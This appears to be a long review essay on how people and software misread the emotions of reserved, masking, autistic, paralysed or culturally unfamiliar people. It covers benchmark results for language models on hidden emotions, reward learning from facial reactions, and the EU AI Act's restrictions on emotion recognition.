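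Livingston and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *The double empathy problem*, arguing that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confuse it with several others. If it can mean misread faces, lost details, low rapport or dislike, almost any difficulty between two groups will seem to confirm it. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs an alternative to the fallacies and injustices of mainstream work.

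The claim that matters for inverse appraisal is narrower than either side's. A non-autistic reader who applies his usual expression model to an autistic person will sometimes be wrong, and the mistake is in his model. If Brewer and colleagues are right that autistic expressions vary from person to person, he has to learn how each person looks when pleased, because a single "autistic" model won't correct the mistake.

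### Camouflaging

Many autistic people camouflage, which means they hide autistic traits and imitate the behaviour others expect, whether deliberately or not. They may copy their peers' gestures, prepare scripts for conversations or find substitutes for eye contact. They do this to keep jobs, make friends and avoid bullying.

van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, measured it with a questionnaire of 25 statements that covers three kinds of strategy: compensating for social difficulties, hiding autistic characteristics and trying to fit in. Researchers in this field call the hiding "masking", although it need not involve covering one emotion with another.

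Camouflaging can make an observer confident about a face he would otherwise have found hard to interpret. He sees a familiar smile and feels sure what it means, but the person may have learned to produce it at suitable moments, and it may have little to do with her feelings. Clinicians can be misled too, and may diagnose her late or not at all.

Autistic people describe camouflaging as exhausting and say they worry about being found out. According to *Does Camouflaging Cause Reduced Quality of Life?*, non-autistic adults who hide similar traits also call it stressful and taxing. People who camouflage more tend to be more anxious and depressed. *The association between autism, camouflaging and anxiety with suicidal ideation in women* found that anxiety explained part of the link between camouflaging and suicidal thoughts.

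These studies can't show whether camouflaging harms people or whether anxious people camouflage more. To find out which comes first, van der Putten and colleagues questioned 332 autistic adults twice, about two years apart. At any one time, people who camouflaged more were more distressed. But between the two surveys, difficulties decreased slightly among those who camouflaged most at the start and increased slightly among those who camouflaged less.

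This doesn't show that camouflaging is good for people. Those who camouflaged most started out with the most difficulties, and unusually high scores tend to move back towards the average. Participants were at least 30, with an average age of 52, so any harm might have happened long before. The second questionnaire came during the pandemic, when many people may have had less company and so less occasion to camouflage.

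### When people can't name what they feel

About half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. But many autistic people don't have alexithymia, and some non-autistic people do, so some researchers suspect that it causes emotional differences that others have attributed to autism.

In *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder...*, Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016) showed emotional videos to 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children and used software to measure their expressions. Children with more alexithymic traits showed less expression, specifically less negative expression. Autistic traits, intelligence and sex made no reliable difference. In Trevisan's later study of undergraduates, those with more alexithymia or depression were less expressive when they watched emotional clips or told stories about their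 lives.

Keating and colleagues found that autistic people used different parts of the face even when the analysis accounted for alexithymia. Alexithymia itself made a person's angry and happy expressions less distinct from each other, which may make a colleague who has it hard to read. An autistic colleague without it may be hard to read because her anger shows mostly in her mouth.

Alexithymia and autistic traits are difficult to separate in small studies. In Brewer's study they correlated at .67, so the researchers could not tell which was responsible for their results. People also report their own alexithymia on a questionnaire, so those who struggle to know their feelings have to judge how well they know them.

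If a diner has alexithymia, someone like Priya may learn no more by asking him about the food than by watching his face. If he shows nothing and says that the stew was "fine", she may take his face and his answer as two independent signs of indifference when both have the same cause. What he orders next week is better evidence, since he can choose a dish without being able to describe his pleasure in it.

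The same weakness affects research. Cheang and colleagues used the narrators' own ratings as the correct answers, so if a narrator misjudged his feelings, a viewer who read them correctly would have scored lower.

### Faces that can't move

People can disagree about what someone with alexithymia or autism feels. Facial paralysis shows the effect of a still face more clearly, because its cause is in the nerves or muscles. People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, can't move some or all of their facial muscles, and many have never been able to smile.

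Kathleen Bogart, a psychologist who has Moebius syndrome, ran a 2014 study with Linda Tickle-Degnen and Nalini Ambady in which observers judged the emotions of people with facial paralysis. The observers rated people with severe paralysis as less happy than people with mild paralysis, but they rated people who expressed more with their voices and bodies as happier. Paying attention to voice and body can therefore recover some of what the face doesn't show.

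Parkinson's disease also often makes the face still. Doctors call this facial masking, although the patient isn't hiding anything. In 2011 Tickle-Degnen and colleagues reported that health practitioners in the United States and Taiwan judged patients with stiller faces to be more depressed and less sociable. In earlier work with Kathleen Lyons, Tickle-Degnen found that patients' still faces misled expert practitioners as well as novices.

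Invented numbers show how a doctor could make this mistake. Suppose 30% of her patients with Parkinson's are depressed. She assumes that 60% of depressed people have a still face, compared with 10% of everyone else, so when she sees a still face she puts the chance of depression at 72%. But if the disease gives a still face to 80% of her depressed patients and 60% of the others, the chance is only 36%. Depression is common in Parkinson's, so she should still consider it, but she needs to ask patients about their mood instead of inferring it from their faces.

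Brief training corrects part of the bias. In 2015 Bogart and Tickle-Degnen taught students about facial paralysis and told them to rely on the body and voice. The students then watched 30-second clips and rated how extraverted each person was. They were less biased against still faces than untrained students, but no better at telling which people were more extraverted than others.

The voice isn't a better guide than the face for everyone. Parkinson's can make the voice quiet and flat as well, and observers judge autistic people less favourably from their voices too. With autistic people, observers' knowledge of autism may help more than attention to a different cue. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* gives some evidence that this knowledge, and the quality of observers' contact with autistic people, affect their judgements.

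### What software measures on these faces

Most researchers who have used facial-expression software with autistic people wanted to measure movement, not to check whether the software recognised feelings. Software can't dislike anyone, but most of this work doesn't show whether it is fairer than a person. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, a 2021 review, found only seven studies that used such tools on autistic people's spontaneous expressions.

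Owada, Kojima and colleagues (2018), in *Computer-analyzed facial expression as a surrogate marker*, analysed the faces of 18 autistic men and 17 other men during a clinical interview, looking for a measure that could track changes in social symptoms during treatment. Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, used automated coding to look for groups of autistic adults with similar patterns of expression. Their approach is more promising for interpreting faces because it doesn't assume that all autistic people express themselves in the same way.

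Trevisan and colleagues used software that estimated emotions from the facial movements it detected. A child who scored lower on "anger" may have felt less, shown less or shown it differently. A program that looks for anger mainly in the eyebrows would underestimate it in the autistic adults whom Keating and colleagues recorded. Face shape could also skew its estimates, so Keating's team moved every expression onto one animated face.

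Software can fail on a paralysed face before it tries to infer emotion. Diego Guarin and colleagues reported in 2020 that programs trained on healthy faces were less accurate at locating the eyes, brows and mouth of patients with facial palsy, and that training on patients' photographs made them more accurate. But a program that traces a paralysed mouth perfectly will still find no smile, and if it treats a missing smile as dissatisfaction, it will label the patient dissatisfied every time.

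## Do machines that read reactions misjudge reserved, masking or unfamiliar people?

A program that finds no smile on a paralysed face and reports dissatisfaction is doing what its developers trained it to do. They showed it thousands of faces labelled with the answers they wanted, so its mistakes depend a great deal on where those labels came from.

### What observers' labels measure

Emotion labels usually come from people who looked at the faces. Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Universality*, describe how this was done for GCC-FER (Global Cross-Cultural Facial Expression Recognition), a set of 23,934 five-second video clips. For the clips of African and South Asian people, which came from YouTube, four trained annotators labeled the dominant expression as neutral or one of six emotions. The researchers dropped any clip the annotators disagreed about.

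The annotators never asked the people in the clips how they felt. A program trained on their labels learns how likely observers are to call a face happy, but Tom and Priya want to know how likely it is that the person is happy.

Suppose a company trains software for Priya's restaurant on 1,000 clips of smiling diners, 600 of whom enjoyed the food and 400 of whom were being polite. Observers label 950 of them happy. Software that always agreed with the observers would score 100% when tested against their labels, but would call at least 350 polite diners happy. More clips labelled in the same way wouldn't correct this, because the software would still be learning to match the observers.

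Observers also interpret faces according to their own culture's habits, and software trained on their labels will tend to reproduce those habits. Dropping the clips that observers disagreed about makes the test easier than real life, because those clips probably include many unfamiliar expressions and imperfect masks. Singh and colleagues also gave their software images of one face at a time, so it could not take an audience into account.

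A mismatch between a person's face and voice does not prove that they are hiding a feeling. Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* that the person may also have mixed feelings or an unusual way of expressing them. They argue that a label of "hidden emotion" needs independent support, either from the person's own report or from an experiment that told the person what to hide. Editing a sad face to look neutral does not provide that support, because nobody in the edited video is concealing anything. The paper is a research proposal and has no results yet.

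### Spotting a managed display

*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* introduces TRACE-Bench, a test with 3,746 questions about 646 videos of social scenes, many of them from films. In one scene, a customer in a shoe shop says he is going to steal a pair. The shop assistant is surprised and anxious but stays friendly.

In one of the five tasks, the model is told what a person feels and must decide whether and how they are managing their display. They may be showing less of the emotion, more of it, a different emotion or just what they feel, or they may be putting on an emotion when they feel none. If the person is managing their display, the model must also give the purpose, the emotion they want to show and the evidence. The table shows scores out of 100.

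| Who answered | Managed displays | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.6 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.6 | 58.0 |
| TRACER, a method built mainly on GPT-5 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| Two people, on 50 questions per task | 72.3 | 79.2 |

This was the hardest task for both the models and the people in the table. GPT-5 scored 41.9 and TRACER 49.9 on the same 50 questions that the people answered, so easier questions do not explain the gap between the models and the people. Both people worked from the same material as the models, but two people are a small sample.

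Models built specifically to recognise emotion did worse. The best of them, Emotion-Qwen, scored 24.2, partly because the researchers could not process the format of about a fifth of its answers. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so current systems may do better than these scores suggest.

The "correct" answers are again observers' readings. A language model drafted a description of each scene, and human annotators corrected it. A film director usually wants the audience to notice that a character is pretending, whereas Nora hopes that Tom won't notice, so her smile is probably harder to see through than an actor's, for people as well as machines.

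The models' most common mistake was to label sincere displays as managed. GPT-5, TRACER and the open model Qwen3-VL did this in 76% to 96% of the cases where annotators had judged that a person was showing just what they felt. At a party where one guest in 20 is masking, even if a program with the lowest of these error rates caught every real case, only about 6% of the guests it flagged would be masking, compared with 5% if it flagged guests at random.

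In another test, the researchers asked models to describe a clip from an emotional perspective, without mentioning that anyone might be hiding something. They then checked 58 moments where the annotated feeling and display differed. GPT-5 named the feeling in 50% of them and mistook the display for the feeling in 19%. In the rest, it made a different error or left the feeling out. Depending partly on how a company words the question, its software could flag nearly everyone as hiding something or treat many false smiles as real.

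### Reasoning from the event

TRACER tries to correct the second kind of mistake by starting from what happened instead of from the face. One model lists what is visible and audible in the scene, without naming any emotions. GPT-5 then appraises the events from each character's position, covering what is at stake for the character, who caused the events, whether they help or harm the character, whether the character can do anything about them, and whether they break a standard the character cares about. Finally, it works out the answer in steps, citing the observations and appraisals behind each one.

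In the shop assistant's case, this means noticing that a theft threatens him and that his job requires him to avoid confrontation. His friendly manner then looks like an effort to stay calm rather than enjoyment.

TRACER's higher score comes more from better explanations than from more accurate classification. It scored 50.3 for citing the right evidence, compared with 23.6 for GPT-5 alone, and 66.5 for identifying the purpose, compared with 56.2. The gap was smaller for deciding whether and how the person was managing the display, at 53.8 compared with 50.9, and TRACER recognised sincere displays less often than GPT-5 did.

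Appraisals also helped when the models only had to describe a clip. With appraisals supplied by a separate analysis, GPT-5 named the right feeling in 60% of the 58 moments instead of 50%. Qwen3-VL's rate of mistaking displays for feelings fell from 27% to 2%, but its other errors and omissions rose from 33% to 47%, so it still often failed to identify the underlying feeling.

### Feelings hidden in words

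Software also reads reactions in text, such as customers' messages. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on FACET, which includes 60 stories in which people express a feeling openly and 60 conversations in which the last speaker hides one behind sarcasm or politeness. The models had to choose from 62 emotions, and only an exact match with the experts' answer counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

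| Model | Chinese: open | Chinese: hidden | English: open | English: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.5 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 23.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 30.8 |
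| Qwen3 235B | 53.6 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 47.5 | 24.7 |

Every model did worse on hidden feelings in both languages. These are mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a gap this consistent is unlikely to be the result of one company's training.

The models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt. In one conversation, a senior colleague calls a junior's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose a word for feeling wronged, while the experts chose aversion or dissatisfaction. A manager who relied on such a reading might comfort an employee who wanted an answer.

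With 62 emotions to choose from, some wrong answers will be close to the right one. The researchers also chose the list partly for its relevance to emotion in Chinese, which may explain some of the drop in English. Expressing a feeling through sarcasm is also different from masking it. When a wife in one of the conversations asks her husband whether she should leave him to his happy chat with his ex-girlfriend, she presumably wants him to notice that she is angry. FACET shows that models miss feelings people convey indirectly, and feelings people are trying to keep secret should be even harder to detect.

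### Unfamiliar people

Singh and colleagues trained a separate program for each of four groups in GCC-FER. Averaged over the seven labels, the programs' answers matched the observers' labels for 63.1% of Caucasian people's expressions, 60.6% of East Asian people's, 60.4% of African people's and 58.3% of South Asian people's.

These differences don't show that software is biased against South Asian people. Each group had its own program, so the comparison can't show how one shared program would perform across all the groups. The clips also came from different sources, YouTube for the African and South Asian groups and an existing dataset for the others. Two annotators and a face-analysis program assigned people to cultural groups by appearance, which can't show where someone grew up.

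The better evidence comes from a shared program, whose average score rose from 54.2% to 61.7% when researchers gave it information about how each group typically moves its facial muscles. This suggests that a single expression model for everybody misses some differences between groups. But the score measures agreement with observers, so the software may be no better at identifying what people felt.

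The 2025 simulation *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues) is weaker evidence about culture than its title suggests. Ten simulated agents moved around a grid, each displaying photographs of one person's posed expressions and classifying its neighbours' faces as the images became more blurred. Recognition of Japanese and Western faces deteriorated at different rates, but the Japanese photographs show only ten women, and the two sets differ in lighting and resolution, as the researchers acknowledge. It is also unclear which faces the agents recognised better. By the end of training, they scored about 0.70 on Western faces and 0.58 on Japanese ones, but the abstract describes the Japanese group as performing better at low blur.

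Software can also misjudge what people in another culture would feel. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, gave six language models 5,250 descriptions of emotional events written by people in 15 countries. The correct answer was the emotion the writer reported, which is much better evidence of feeling than an observer's guess. GPT-4o was right about three quarters of the time overall, but only about 62% of the time on events from the hardest countries. Events from China and Zambia were difficult for every model.

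Telling a model to answer as someone from the writer's country did not reliably help. GPT-4o reached 67% on Chinese events when it answered as a Chinese person, but another model, Mistral, did slightly better on them as a Brazilian (48%) than as a Chinese person (45%). The descriptions date from the 1990s and the models saw English translations, so translation may explain some of the difficulty. The study also tested how well models infer feelings from descriptions of events, so a model could do well on it and still misread someone who hides their feelings behind a polite expression.

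*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 598 European American and Latin American participants from an earlier study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans favoured emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, over those that bring people together, such as friendliness and guilt. Latin Americans did the reverse. The models answered as members of each group, and when answering as European Americans, all six favoured the emotions that bring people together.

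The models also gave nearly the same answer each time, whereas people's answers varied widely. A model with these assumptions could make Priya's mistake of applying one set of smile rates to everybody. These results don't show that models do this when reading people's reactions, because the models were only playing a person.

Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* They asked ten models that process both images and text about the thoughts and feelings of people in scenes from many cultures, and the best answered 93.9% of the questions correctly. But the researchers suspect that models often chose the right answer because it was the kindest option. A model with that habit would do well on pictures of weddings but would interpret all of Ada's smiles as sincere.

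### An audit by race

The clearest evidence that commercial software has treated groups differently comes from *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, and both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones.

Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players who were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles grew wider. A Black man with a reserved face could therefore have avoided the higher contempt rating only by smiling broadly.

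Rhue did not know what the players felt, so the audit can't measure how often either service was wrong about an individual. It is still strong evidence of bias, because there is no obvious reason why Black players should have felt angrier than white players with the same smile. Companies have changed their software since 2018, so the result can't replace a test of today's products.

### What would a robot learn from Ada and Leon?

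None of these tests measured whether misreading a face led to a wrong conclusion about what the person wants. That could happen in systems that use people's reactions as a reward, the score a machine learns to increase.

In 2020 Yuchen Cui and colleagues published an early example, the EMPATHIC framework. A camera recorded people's faces as they watched a computer-controlled agent perform a task badly, and a neural network learned to estimate from their reactions how good or bad each event was for the task. The network could then use people's reactions to rank events, improve the agent's behaviour from live reactions, and judge a robot arm's movements in a different task.

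The researchers had set the task, so they knew which events were good. This gave them better labels than observers' guesses about happiness would have been. But the people watching the agent had little reason to be polite to it.

Suppose a serving robot learns from diners' faces in this way, and Ada smiles 90% of the time whatever it does. If the robot compares her reactions across different ways of serving, it will find no difference and learn nothing about her taste. If it compares her with other diners, it will conclude that she loves everything it does, including its mistakes.

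Leon smiles at 30% of what he likes and 20% of what he dislikes. If the robot compares his smiles with other diners', it will infer that he dislikes everything and keep changing what he was happy with. Comparing his reactions with one another is better but slow. Suppose the robot tries a way of serving that he likes and one that he dislikes, ten times each. The one he likes will get more smiles about 60% of the time, the two will tie 18% of the time, and the one he dislikes will get more smiles 22% of the time. With an expressive diner who smiles at 80% of what she likes and 10% of what she dislikes, the one she likes would almost always get more smiles.

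Some engineers use brain signals instead of facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses error-related potentials, which are brain responses to seeing a mistake, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. A program estimated the probability that each recording contained this response. The robot's reward combined one minus that probability with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

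A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting anything. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time with brain signals, 54% with detailed rewards written by engineers, and never with rewards based only on completion and collisions. Kim and colleagues replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to what the simulated arm did.

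Ada's good manners might not affect such a signal, and Leon's still face wouldn't matter. But the recordings came from people who saw a robot violate their expectations, and people can like things they didn't expect. If the robot surprised Leon with a better table, it might record an error. Reading the signal would also take away Ada's choice to smile and keep her opinion of the stew from Priya, because the machine would reveal it anyway.

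### What could fix it

An obvious fix is to compare each person's reactions with their own usual ones, known as a personal baseline. This should help, because much of the link between faces and feelings in Cowen and colleagues' recordings was specific to the individual, and Brewer and colleagues' results suggest that autistic people differ from one another as well as from everyone else. A personal baseline would stop a robot from rating Leon lower for being reserved.

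But comparing someone's reactions only with their own average discards the average itself. If Leon likes everything on the menu, he will smile 30% of the time at every dish, and a robot that looks only for departures from his average will find none. It would also find none if he disliked everything and smiled 20% of the time at every dish. A baseline doesn't help with Ada either, because she smiles the same way at dishes she likes and dishes she dislikes.

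Software can also explicitly model how people manage their emotions, with separate estimates of what a person feels, what they show and why the two might differ. TRACER goes some way towards this, but its results show that it still needs a realistic starting estimate of how often people mask in a given situation. Without one, it will detect masking too often. Wang and Zhou suggest using longer recordings that cover the time before, during and after an interaction. For Ada, that would include the moment when Priya goes back to the kitchen.

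Developers could instead train the expression model on cases where they already know what people wanted, as EMPATHIC did and as Priya could with the list from Leon's sister. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, their version of this method gives the best estimates the behaviour allows, as long as people's habits stay the same. They tested it on simulated agents and robot demonstrations, not on faces, so its value for reading emotional reactions is plausible but unproven.

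The simplest way to learn the known preferences is to ask people. Kim and colleagues object that questions interrupt and tire people, which is true if a robot asks after every movement, but it could ask much less often. The robot might invite diners to rank ten dishes privately, on a card that Priya never sees, and then compare the rankings with their reactions to the same dishes. People can be wrong about their own tastes, and those with alexithymia may find the ranking hard, but a private ranking removes much of the reason to be polite.

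The robot could then keep counting Leon's occasional smiles and, if Ada smiled the same way at every dish, rely on her card instead.

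## What does the law restrict, and does the science support it?

If Priya's restaurant were in the European Union, the 2024 AI Act would let her robot read Ada's and Leon's faces as long as she told them about it. But it would forbid her to use the same software to check whether her waiters were happy.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act counts an AI system as emotion recognition if its purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data (European Commission, *Article 3*). It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

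The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define "biometric" and "emotion" broadly. Voices, gait, typing rhythm, heartbeats and brain signals count as biometric, so a robot that read Leon's brain signals instead of his face would still meet the definition. Satisfaction counts as an emotion, and a company can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude".

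A broadcaster can count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera without using emotion recognition. If its software infers from the smiles that a newsreader is happy, the definition applies. In the formula's terms, the Act regulates software that infers the felt emotion, e, but not software that only records the display, x.

The definition doesn't mention preferences. A robot might turn facial expressions directly into a score for each way of serving, as EMPATHIC did, without labeling any emotion. The Commission reads the definition broadly in its guidelines, which suggests the Act would still apply, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

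### A ban, a list and a notice

Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission reads "workplace" to include job applicants, contractors and volunteers, and applies the education ban to admissions tests.

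Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses. Companies that supply high-risk systems must meet requirements including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The accuracy requirement will help only if developers test their software against what people felt rather than observers' labels.

Article 50(3) adds a duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must receive the notice by the time they are first exposed to the system, even if the software only analyses a recording later. The notice need not explain why the system is there, although data protection law separately requires that explanation.

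Priya could probably comply by putting a clear sign at the door. But the sign would also tell every diner that they were being watched, which may change how they behave. Ada would presumably keep smiling, and some people who used to frown at the stew might start smiling too.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It also gave some companies longer to mark AI-generated content, but this delay doesn't extend to the other transparency duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

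| Date | What applies to emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities' powers to enforce the ban |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | The requirements for high-risk systems |

A shop that reads its customers' emotions has to tell them, and data protection law applies to its software, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027.

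### Where the Commission draws the line

The 2025 guidelines work through many borderline cases.

| Use | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from written text | Not emotion recognition | Text is not biometric data |
| Inferring employees' emotions from how they type | Banned | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger from their voices | Banned | They are at work |
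| Tracking callers' anger from their voices | Not banned, but high-risk | They are customers |
| Using emotion software only to train staff | Not banned if the results stay away from HR and can't affect their jobs | The employer gains no hold over them |
| Concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Banned | The software infers a feeling |
| Detecting a driver's tiredness | Not emotion recognition | Tiredness is a physical state |
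| Detecting burnout or depression among staff | Banned | The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing |
| Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions | Not banned | Medical reasons |

Oddly, the ban stops an employer from using software to judge a worker's mood from her voice on a call, but apparently not from transcribing the call and analysing her words. There is little scientific reason to trust text more, since language models also have trouble detecting feelings hidden in words. A better defence of the distinction is that people choose their words more freely than their tone of voice.

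Separating customers from staff is also difficult in practice. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the example of a technology company that runs sentiment analysis on its sales calls. The ban protects the salesperson but not the customer. Even if the software scored only the customers' voices, a manager could treat a run of angry customers as evidence against the salesperson.

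The Commission accepts that an emotion recognition system used on a football crowd will sometimes analyse the security staff as well. It places such systems outside the ban if staff are not the target, but expects operators to avoid screening staff where possible and to make sure that any screening has no adverse consequences for them. A camera in Priya's dining room would raise the same problem whenever a waiter crossed the room.

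The legal definition of emotion excludes tiredness and pain. Excluding tiredness is easier to justify, because a warning to a drowsy driver can prevent a crash. Excluding pain is harder to justify, because people are poor at telling real pain from faked pain. A warehouse worker who says her back hurts could face serious consequences if software classifies her as pretending. The emotion ban wouldn't protect her, though data protection law might.

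The two legal exceptions, for safety and treatment, are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use emotion recognition on staff to prevent theft. For treatment, the Commission accepts only certified medical devices. An employer may monitor stress where it creates a specific danger, such as among people who handle dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to assess their performance.

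It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign. The definition in Article 3 mentions both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to exclude intentions, while the Commission interprets it in its guidelines as including them.

### Does the evidence support the reasons?

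Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the reasons for the ban. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of software that infers emotions. The main shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also notes that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and within a single person.

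The three shortcomings match criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review. The evidence for the six concerns varies in kind, and some of it is much better than the rest.

| Concern in Recital 44 | Kind of evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reliability: people often feel an emotion without making the expected face | Studies that provoke an emotion and count the expected faces | Strong for reading one person, weaker for averages over many people |
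| Lack of specificity: people make the same face without the emotion | Studies of faces when the emotion is absent, such as Girard's recordings of smiles | Good for smiles, thin for most other expressions |
| Limited generalisability: what works for some people fails for others | Comparisons of groups, and Rhue's audit of how software rated Black and white players | Good on unequal treatment, thin on how often software is wrong about feelings |
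| Variation across cultures | Mostly questionnaires and judgements of photographs | Good on opinions and interpretation, weak on what faces actually do |
| Variation across situations | Experiments that change who is watching, such as the roulette game with friends and strangers | Strong |
| Variation within one person | Recordings of the same person alone and in company | Suggestive, from small samples |

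The evidence supports the recital's point about situations, but the recital relies on culture more than the evidence justifies. It also doesn't explicitly mention people whose faces are always less expressive, such as those with Parkinson's disease, although some of the clearest mistakes involve them.

These concerns are about reading individuals and don't show that faces contain no information. Cowen and colleagues found that an audience's average facial expression predicted its average feeling quite well. The European Commission's treatment of crowds happens to fit this result, since it doesn't count a system as emotion recognition if the system measures a crowd's general noise and mood without reading individuals. But its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class concert cameras as high-risk if they read each person's emotions to judge the audience's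 mood.

### What if the software worked?

Recital 44 also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the software making mistakes. Emotion recognition is intrusive, and employers and schools have more power than workers and students, so using it could lead to people being treated badly.

Suppose an employer wants to find the 20 people on a staff of 200 who have lost interest in their jobs. If the software is right about 80% of the interested and 80% of the uninterested, it will flag 16 of the 20 but also 36 of the other 180, so fewer than a third of those flagged will be uninterested. If it is right about 99% of each group, it will flag nearly all of the 20 and about two of the others.

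Better software has nearly removed the objection that emotion recognition is unreliable. But workers can no longer hide their unhappiness from their employer by looking cheerful. A waiter may have to smile at a rude customer as part of his job, but he doesn't have to tell his employer how he feels about it, and accurate software would take away that choice.

The discrimination objection to emotion recognition software is partly about reliability. If the software wrongly rates Black workers as angrier, better software should correct the ratings. But an employer could still use accurate software to single out people with depression.

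*Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the EU's ban on emotion recognition in education, argues that the ban rests on the unequal relationship between institutions and the people in them. It points out that the Act sets no level of accuracy at which emotion recognition becomes acceptable in schools. It therefore rejects the view of critics who think the EU relied too much on the weak science and that the ban could lose its foundation once the technology improves.

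The ban's scope supports this interpretation. Emotion recognition software is no more reliable on shoppers than on cashiers, so unreliability can't explain why a supermarket may use it on shoppers but not on cashiers. Nor can it explain the exception for staff training, since the software makes the same mistakes whether or not HR sees the results. The employer's power over its staff explains both rules. The recital still cites both unreliability and the imbalance of power, though, and a court could give more weight to either.

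### Is the ban too narrow?

If the ban is based on differences in power, it leaves out some of the people with the least power, such as those stopped by the police, who can't leave as easily as a diner can. For example, the 2026 draft guidelines class police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from someone's face, gait and movements as high-risk, not banned.

People may not be told when the police use emotion recognition on them. The duty to inform has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, with safeguards. According to the Commission's 2026 transparency guidelines, this exception is looser than the others in Article 50, which require a law that explicitly authorises secret use. For emotion recognition, it is enough that the rules on police powers permit it.

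From 2016 to 2019, the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project on an automated lie detector for travellers at borders. An animated border guard questioned volunteers through a webcam while software looked for signs of deception in small facial movements. The idea had the same weaknesses as SPOT, the American airport programme.

The AI Act doesn't ban such a system, because travellers are neither at work nor at school. Annex III lists lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk when border authorities or the police use them. Supporters could argue that a warning of violence may save a life, and that high-risk systems must at least meet some standards. But those standards don't apply until December 2027, and meeting them wouldn't make a nervous face evidence of a lie.

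### Is it too broad, or inconsistent?

Other critics object that the rules restrict harmless uses. The ban covers software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings, even if a team uses it only to avoid conflict. Under the draft guidelines, a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood is high-risk even if nobody else sees the results. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that this example will cause debate in the wearables industry.

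The objection is stronger for the watch. A wearer can take it off, and no manager is involved, so the argument about unequal power hardly applies. The Commission regards inferring a user's emotions as intrusive in itself. Mistakes could also harm the wearer, for example if someone with alexithymia believed a false reading that he was calm. High-risk status makes the watch more expensive to develop but doesn't prevent its sale.

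The people with the most to lose from using the software in team meetings may not be the ones who want it. A junior employee would find it hard to object if her manager proposed it, and there would be a record of her tone whatever the software was originally meant for.

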